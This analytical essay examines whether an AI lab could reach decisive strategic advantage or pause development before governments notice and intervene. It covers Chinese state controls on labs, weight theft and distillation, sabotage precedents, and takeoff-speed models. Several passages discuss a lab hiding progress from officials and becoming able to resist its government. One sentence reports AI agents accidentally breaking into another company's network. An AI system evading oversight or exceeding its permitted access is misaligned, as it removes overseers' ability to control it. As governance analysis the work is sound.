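The Chinese state got a stake in DeepSeek on the founder's terms. In June 2026 the lab raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, at a valuation above $50 billion. Most investors had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, which gave them no votes and locked up their money for five years. China's national AI investment fund was the only exception, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The fund had planned to lead the round but put in only about $150 million, as Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s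 most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports.

That buys about 0.3% of the company, while Liang controls roughly 84%, by the estimate in CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*. The fund can't outvote him, but as a direct shareholder it can ask to inspect the accounts. Those might show a jump in spending on computing, but not what the computers had produced.

The 2017 National Intelligence Law gives the state a much broader claim on companies. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. Chinese officials point out that the law also requires agencies to respect people's legal rights, but it sets out no procedure for refusing a request. Agents would have to know that a lab's newest model existed before they could ask for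 its weights, but if they did ask, the lab would have little hope of refusing and couldn't safely tell the public.

### Registration gaps and security reviews

Since 2023, companies have had to file generative AI models with regulators before offering them to the public. Officials mainly want to know whether a model will produce politically unacceptable content. Qian analyzed more than 6,000 of these records in *China's AI Landscape* and found that they cover model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry. Most updates don't appear in the registry. It also doesn't cover companies' internal use or unpublished research, so a Chinese lab wouldn't have to file a model it kept to itself.

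Security reviews let officials intervene after a company does something they dislike. Regulators can examine how a company handles data, whether a foreign investment threatens national security, and whether a deal moves restricted technology abroad. The consequences can be harsh, as two cases involving consumer technology companies show.

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, who controlled the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's $37 billion listing, which would have been the largest ever. Regulators then made Ant reorganize under closer supervision by the central bank. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion.

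The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021, reportedly after Chinese officials suggested it wait. The internet regulator opened a cybersecurity review on July 2 and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app two days later. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, paid a fine of about $1.2 billion, and could not sign up new users again until January 2023.

Neither company fought the government in court, and both stayed in private hands. But a government can suspend a listing or remove an app only if the company has one. To stop a lab developing an unreleased model, officials would have to target its computers, money or people.

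### Computing power, contracts and money

China's shortage of advanced chips gives the state power over any lab that wants to grow. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the largest known Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about five times that amount. According to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, President Trump has said that Beijing mostly refuses to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants them to develop their own.

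The government is also building a national network to pool computing from public and private data centers, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). China's new five-year plan calls for national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. If that system works as intended, officials could see a lab's use of shared computing rise and redirect that computing to other users. It may not work that well yet, since RAND found that the state allocates AI chips inefficiently.

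A Chinese lab that got far ahead would probably do so through a better method, because it couldn't outspend American labs on chips. Officials would have more trouble noticing a better method than a giant data center. But the lab would then need many chips to run thousands of copies of its model, and asking for them could reveal the advance. DeepSeek recently favored state-backed investors that could offer computing power over investors that could offer only money. War on the Rocks attributes this more to the chip shortage than to loyalty.

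Procurement is a gentler way for the state to influence AI companies. Ministries and state-owned enterprises can buy from labs that cooperate, and the agency that oversees the largest state enterprises has pushed them to adopt AI. This matters to companies that depend on sales, but it mattered much less to DeepSeek because Liang's hedge fund had financed it from the beginning.

Foreign private investment is also getting scarcer. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. AI deals involving state-linked investors rose from fewer than 10 a year before 2018 to more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026). In 2026 Beijing reportedly began requiring its approval before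 Moonshot AI, StepFun or ByteDance could accept American capital.

### Keeping people and technology in China

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than their seniority, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By late September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). To decide whom to restrict, officials have to learn who matters at each lab, which would help them if they ever wanted to question or move the staff.

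Chinese regulators have ordered an AI company to undo its sale to a foreign buyer even though it had moved abroad. A Chinese startup founded Manus, which makes AI agents, in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus for $2 billion. Chinese regulators started reviewing the deal in January, barred two of the founders from leaving China in March, and ordered the companies to undo the completed sale in April, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By August, Manus was resuming independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

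Registering in Singapore didn't protect Manus, because its founders were within reach of the Chinese authorities and its developers had worked in Beijing and Wuhan. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, as saying the lesson for other founders is that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

The Commerce Ministry then discussed export controls on AI models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), which cites a July 7 Reuters report. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that are banned or require a license.

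Under the draft, a license would be necessary to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (individual weights).
- It ranks in the global top ten on public measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure and of models trained on what the state calls "core data". Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

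The list was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies the day the ministries published the draft. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster.

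Other labs changed their products before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. In June, OpenAI similarly held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

None of these rules would stop a lab from training a powerful model and using it privately inside China. The top-ten test relies on public rankings, so it would miss a model that nobody outside the lab had seen.

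### Why Beijing prefers steering to seizing

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has so many ways to influence a company that it rarely needs to own one. Chinese leaders want AI used throughout the economy, and private firms with talented young engineers build most of the best models. Beijing can compel these firms to cooperate but not to stay at the frontier. If the state took over a leading lab, its researchers might leave and extra layers of reporting might slow its work.

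The article lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- A lab becomes strategically indispensable and resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident, such as a major cyberattack or widespread unrest.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
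- American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's.
- The state loses control over computing, for instance because labs use foreign clusters or foreign capital structures.

A Chinese lab near a decisive advantage would be indispensable, so it would meet the first condition as soon as it refused an official request. A plan to pause could count as a refusal if Beijing wanted the next model quickly. If a lab in California pulled far ahead, that alone could meet the fourth condition, and Beijing might tighten its control of Chinese labs, including any that wanted to slow down.

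Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, mandatory access, control over the lab's computing power and direct instructions, and to take formal ownership only if these failed. The delay in taking ownership would make little difference to a lab's plan for an exit, since officials with access to the model and control of the chips could already decide what happened next.

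The Cairo Review also finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, in contrast to Anthropic's work with the NSA. A later report from the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) includes an annex on Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. If the labs' military ties are closer than The Cairo Review found, officials probably see more of what the labs are developing.

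### Where the controls leak

Chinese companies sometimes go against the state's wishes. Ma criticized the regulators, Didi listed in New York, and Manus sold itself to Meta. In September 2026, China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. In all these cases, the companies acted first and officials responded later. Officials took two days to act against Didi, but they ordered Manus's sale undone about four months after it was announced, when it had already closed. If a lab's plan could succeed within that time, punishment might come too late.

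Local governments have their own aims. Cities and provinces compete for AI companies with subsidies, Qian finds, and a successful lab can help a local official's career. An official who suspected a favorite company was hiding something might protect it or hesitate to send alarming news to Beijing. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on January 3, 2020, for warning colleagues about a new virus, and the central government didn't publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until January 20. A lab with local protection might gain some weeks, but local officials would then be its partners.

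Many Chinese labs publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so regulators cannot recall every copy after release. The House Homeland Security Committee considers these releases a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, so they may show obedience to the state more than independence from it. State media promise that open releases will stay easy. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* describes the planned automatic licenses as "immediate approval upon filing". Colville asks whether these licenses will only add paperwork or become a new way to control open models.

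Publishing weights would be a poor way to end the danger, because it would give everyone the same model and give up the lab's lead. If a suitable safety method existed, publishing it would be the lab-led exit that a Chinese lab could most plausibly carry out without permission. The October list mostly covers models, agents, chips, data and security tools, and a safety method wouldn't obviously fall under any of them. A researcher could post one online in an afternoon, and the draft rules exempt technology that is already public.

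A Chinese lab could also get around the controls by setting up a foreign subsidiary. Researchers who already live abroad don't need a travel permit, and the lab could rent foreign data centers that Chinese officials can't inspect. However, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that deploying a restricted model overseas would count as an export under the draft. The founders usually have family, property and most of their staff in China, so the lab would probably have to move before it became important enough for officials to care.

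Officials might also fail to recognize how powerful a model was. In January 2026, Xi Jinping compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). These comparisons suggest he sees AI as a source of growth rather than a weapon that one company could use to dominate the world. RAND found in 2025 that Beijing's discussions of AI focused more on industrial uses than on AGI. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek will keep pursuing AGI, so the lab may take the idea more seriously than some of its regulators.

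Still, officials had noticed Liang before most foreigners did. Premier Li Qiang invited him to a meeting on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The new interest in hacking tools suggests that Beijing's views are changing, as Washington's changed after Mythos.

### How this differs from the United States

Beijing starts with more control than Washington. Even before a crisis, it has party members inside the companies, a say in who gets chips, and lists of researchers who need permission to travel. Washington had to improvise much of its system in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. But neither government has routine access to a lab's unreleased models, and Washington has an advantage because some American labs have let in outside evaluators.

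The Chinese government isn't always faster than the US government. Both act quickly when they use existing powers and take longer to create new ones. China acted against Didi in two days and Ant in ten, while the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. China's export rules for AI models took more than three months to get from reported meetings to a draft, and they were still unfinished in December. The White House produced its voluntary testing framework in 63 days.

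The biggest difference from the United States is that a Chinese company has less recourse after the first order. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, and it won its first court relief within a month. In China, security review decisions on foreign investment are final by law, and judges answer to the party. A founder who objects in public may suffer as Ma did. Chinese companies can still bargain quietly, as Liang seems to have done over DeepSeek's shares, but to do so they have to tell officials what they have.

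A private exit by a Chinese lab would be difficult but not impossible. A small team could keep an unreleased model secret for a couple of months, and it might publish a safety method before anyone stopped it. A plan that took nine months and thousands of scarce chips is very unlikely to stay private. In the hypothetical example with two talkative party members, the plan stays secret that long only about one time in eight, and the lab would still have to find the computing power without attracting attention. If officials found out, no court would protect the lab's pause, and the officials could put its model to work for the state.

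## The record of theft, sabotage and pressure against foreign technology programs

A government that learned of a powerful model in another country's lab couldn't give the lab orders, but it could try to steal the model, damage the project or put pressure on the host government. States have done all of these to foreign technology programs. The thefts from AI companies are recent and mostly involve China. The sabotage and bombing happened mainly in the Middle East, where most of the targets were nuclear sites.

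### An engineer at Google

The best-documented theft from a frontier AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied confidential files to a personal account. He took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large models, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). While still employed at Google, he founded a Chinese startup whose pitch included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

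Ding's case is weaker evidence of state theft than it first seemed. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing.

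Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after his first upload. Greenblatt gives a lone lab a lead of nine months at most, so a thief who stayed hidden for 22 months could have taken everything the lab produced while it was ahead. Ding stole designs, which take time to turn into working machines, but someone who stole model weights could use the model as soon as they had enough chips.

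Spies have also penetrated projects with much stricter security than Google's. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans first tested one. The Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. Much of the delay came from having to produce the plutonium. A government that stole model weights would similarly need chips to run them, but this would be a smaller obstacle, since China's labs already have enough chips to run some copies of a large model.

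### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the lab's computers. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Labs often do this with their own models, but American labs forbid competitors to do it with theirs.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges from May through July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Chinese companies also had access that was legal under American export law. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of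 Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*.

On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. They wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, a much weaker charge than directing it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry rejected the claims as "groundless and legally unsound", and the American labs have commercial reasons to make them. But one person familiar with Z.AI's plans said that its next flagship model is late partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This gives the accusation some support,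 since such safeguards would hardly slow a company that wasn't copying.

Copying can start soon after a model's release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and in July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of trying to extract the model's abilities. A lab could prevent this kind of copying by keeping its best model private. For public models, Anthropic claimed in October that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. A rival government that could no longer learn much from a model's answers would have more reason to try to steal the weights.

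### Keeping the weights from a state

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways an attacker could get at a model's weights and defined five levels of security. Only the fifth is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and the researchers thought protecting against such attackers would take several years and much more investment. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy did not require the new measures to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company.

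No lab has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of its leading model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because the thief would hide it and the lab might not notice or might keep quiet. Weights can spread fast. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta shared the model with approved researchers.

A lab can make theft harder by giving fewer people and machines access to the weights, though this hinders its own research somewhat. It could also ask for help from its host government's intelligence agencies, which know best how such attackers work, but this would probably make its work less secret at home. I think a leading state that knew about the model would have a good chance of getting the weights within nine months unless the lab took one of these steps.

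### Nuclear programs attacked before they were finished

Iran's nuclear program is the closest precedent for a long campaign against a strategic technology. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment uses machines called centrifuges to make uranium usable in reactors or, at higher levels, in bombs. The first known sabotage of the plant's centrifuges was Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. An early version was circulating by late 2007. In 2009 or early 2010 Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but the plant recovered within months.

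The campaign then became more violent. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. In April 2021, sabotage caused an explosion that cut power at Natanz. The damage slowed the plant but also gave the government a reason to go further, and within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, the closest it had come to weapons grade.

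Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22, almost 23 years after the public learned about Natanz. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes set the program back by up to two years. But international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran could have moved before or after the bombing. Copies of a model's weights would be much easier to move. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026.

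The table compares how long attackers waited in this and other cases. The dates of discovery are approximate because intelligence agencies often know about a program before the public does.

| Program | Discovery | First known attack | Interval | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's Osirak reactor | France agrees to sell it, 1975 | Explosion damages parts in a French factory, April 1979 | About 3½ years | Israel bombed the reactor in 1981; Iraq started a larger secret program |
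| Iran's Natanz plant | Opposition group reveals it, August 2002 | Stuxnet, between 2007 and 2009 | 5 to 7 years | Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | Israel obtains photographs, March 2007 | Israeli bombing, September 2007 | 6 months | Syria didn't retaliate or rebuild |
| China's atomic bomb | American satellite photographs, early 1960s | None | None | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |

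Israel moved fastest against Syria because the reactor was nearly ready, and bombing it after it started could have spread radioactive material. Iran took years to master enrichment, which gave its enemies time to try diplomacy, sanctions and sabotage first. The attackers seem to have timed their actions by how soon they thought it would be too late. A government that thought a lab was months from a decisive advantage would probably act as quickly as Israel did in Syria. Six months could be soon enough to catch a lone lab before its lead ran out, although Israel already had trained pilots and a nearby target.

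A rival might already have done some of the preparation for sabotage. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned that hackers backed by the Chinese state were seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. The advisory describes the hacking as feeding an espionage system, but a state could also use such access for sabotage.

### Data centers in the Iran war

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war began, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026). An Iranian news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what such centers did for the American military. The US military ran Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted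 that work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and the next day Iran hit the Amazon site in Bahrain again, according to News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026). Iran struck the site once more in July, and the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response. By August the two countries had hit at least five data centers in all (CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026)).

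The outages lasted longer than many AI labs' leads over their rivals would. More than six months after the first strikes, the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had restored only five services at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Customers could move their data to other regions. A lab could likewise save its weights, but it would have to find other chips. A site full of AI chips is also a larger and more expensive target than the ones Iran hit. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, though by September it hadn't signed the lease. At the article's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's share would put at least $50 billion of equipment within 200 miles of Iran.

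Bostrom's plan to spread an AGI company's data centers across several countries looks riskier after this war, because a rival may find foreign sites much easier to attack.

### A host with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so their attackers could expect to survive any retaliation. An attack on a lab in California or Beijing would be far more dangerous, because the United States or China could destroy the attacker.

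China's first bomb is a better comparison for a conflict between great powers. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack its program without provocation. China couldn't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, so fear of a Chinese nuclear strike can't fully explain the restraint. Some officials also argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power. Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe the same of an American lab near a decisive advantage.

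Nuclear weapons don't deter everyone, either. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia didn't respond with a nuclear attack. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. A rival government that believed a foreign lab was about to end its independence might reason the same way, but in peacetime it would probably doubt the threat enough to act more like Johnson.

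Of the methods in this record, theft is the most applicable to a leading AI lab and bombing the least. People have already stolen from American AI companies, and the penalties were small. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the United States hadn't put any Chinese company on its main trade blacklist over distillation. Covert sabotage falls in between, because Stuxnet shows that a state can damage a program for months before the victim understands why, but the United States could retaliate far more harshly than Iran could.

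### Chips, minerals and markets

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese labs stayed competitive partly by renting American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for much of that computing. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Z.AI's delayed model may slip into 2027 or later.

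Such controls would help an American lab with a nine-month lead by slowing its foreign competitors. They also make theft more attractive, since a stolen model would save those competitors the computing needed to train their own.

China's strongest economic weapon is its control of rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. It began requiring export licenses for several of them in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, and Ford had to stop a Chicago car plant for a week that May. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. Under a deal between Trump and Xi, China then suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Supplies hadn't fully recovered by September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

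Beijing changed American technology policy within weeks without stealing or attacking anything. A similar threat to mineral supplies could persuade a president to restrain an AI lab, because carmakers and arms manufacturers facing shortages would complain to the White House.

The European Union's leverage is mostly over sales. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Based on Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, a 3% fine would be about $1.4 billion, less than 2% of what the company raised in its stock offering. A lab that kept its model secret would have nothing to withdraw from the market, and it could give up its European customers if it cared more about its plan than about revenue.

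### The US-China talks on AI

In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He estimated the American lead at a year or more, whereas Amodei usually estimates six to twelve months.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should use their AI dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

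Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This goes further than the pledge Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

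The reported results of the talks include no limits on what labs may train and no inspections. A promise about military decisions wouldn't reassure Beijing about a company that was automating its own research, and neither government could use the talks to prove that a lab had paused. The incident channel could be more useful if both sides staff it and respond. If an American lab's agents broke into Chinese networks by accident, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened. Beijing could also use it to ask about a lab that worried it before trying anything riskier, though Washington could answer only if it knew what the lab was doing.

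## Takeoff speed against government reaction time

A government with every legal power it needs can still act too late. Whether it does depends on two clocks. The lab's clock starts at the first sign an outsider could detect, such as a shift of chips from customers to secret research, and stops when the lab has ended the danger. The government's clock measures how long officials take to notice that sign, decide what to do and enforce the decision. A lab-led exit can stay private only if:

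*time from first detectable sign to completion < time to notice + time to decide + time to enforce*

Suppose a lab needs 120 days to reach decisive strategic advantage, while officials need 60 days to notice, 20 to decide and 10 to enforce. The government finishes on day 90, a month before the lab does. If the lab hides its progress well enough that noticing takes 100 days, the government finishes on day 130, ten days too late.

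The lab might become able to resist its government weeks before it completes its plan, and officials would then have to act before it gained that ability. Greenblatt estimates that competitors would catch up with a lone lab in only two to nine months, so the plan could fail even if the government reacts too slowly to stop it.

### How quickly AI could speed up its own development

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens once a lab can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips constant, so all the progress comes from better software, which lets the same chips do more research and produce still better software.

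The result depends heavily on a number Davidson and Houlden call r, the return on research. Each time research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles roughly r times. If r is 1.2, doubling the effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can do about 2.3 times as much research. That is more than the doubling that produced the gain, so the next round goes faster. If r is 0.8, doubling the effort yields only about 1.7 times as much research, and progress slows. Their median guess for r is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress accelerates, at least at first, at about 60%.

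Progress can accelerate gradually. In the model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p reflects how much extra research labor helps when the number of chips stays fixed. If p is 0.3 (an illustrative value) and r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. If r is 3.6, it takes about 14% less, and if r is 0.4, it takes 37% more.

The initial speed therefore matters a great deal. Effective compute, which combines the computing power used to develop AI with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. If half of that growth comes from software, software efficiency has been doubling about every seven months. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that full automation would initially make software progress eight times as fast, so a doubling would take about 27 days. Ten doublings, equal to three years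 of recent AI progress, would take just under eight months. The same gain would take about two months if the initial speed-up were 32 times, the top of their range, and about two and a half years if it were two times, the bottom.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations vary all the parameters at once and include a limit on how good software can get. They give about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, about a 40% chance of that much within four months, and about a 20% chance of ten years of progress within one year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and this jump would start from systems that already match human experts. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

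The simulation assumes that nobody pauses to understand what is happening, make sure the work is safe or assess legal risk. A lab that meant to use its lead for safety work would do all of these things, so its takeoff would take longer than the simulated one. The simulation also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would shorten the takeoff.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers more stages. The first is an automated coder, an AI that can replace a lab's whole coding staff. The second is an AI that also matches the best human at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The last is superintelligence. In the median case, better taste alone doesn't produce an accelerating loop, because each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the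 last. After adjusting for factors the model omits, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a 30% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of under three years.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecast a somewhat slower takeoff after adding the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods. One of the forecasters also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations, because he worried about delays that no model had included. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the strength of the feedback from the delay between a gain in ability and the faster research that follows. A lab could have strong feedback and still move slowly if every round had to wait for a training run.

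The August update states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible, without a government slowdown.

### Has the acceleration started?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if labs stopped adding people and chips. By their test, it could if the product of three numbers exceeds one. The first is the return on research, which they put at about 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much more research a lab gets done when its models improve. The third is how much models improve when algorithms do, which they estimate at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability.

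The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes the lab about 15% more productive at research (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if the switch had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent. Claude gained 16 points in that time, and surveyed Anthropic engineers said it had made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point. To reach the 15% threshold, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain was probably further below the threshold. They also say the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out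 a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A lab's falling short of the threshold is less reassuring for a government than it may seem, because labs are constantly adding chips and staff, which can speed up progress without a self-sustaining loop. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts recent growth in the index at about 15 points a year. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, when it was also below the threshold, or at least hadn't clearly passed it.

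The developers' own reports support this, though they are hard to compare. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses AI, and the company could be using it inefficiently. Independent numbers are lower. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

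Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Futures model, estimates that AI makes coding at AI companies twice as fast. He thinks the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up would mean AI could replace the coders. Going from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts that point in spring 2028. In AI Futures Project's full model, each doubling is shorter than the last as AI takes over more of the work.

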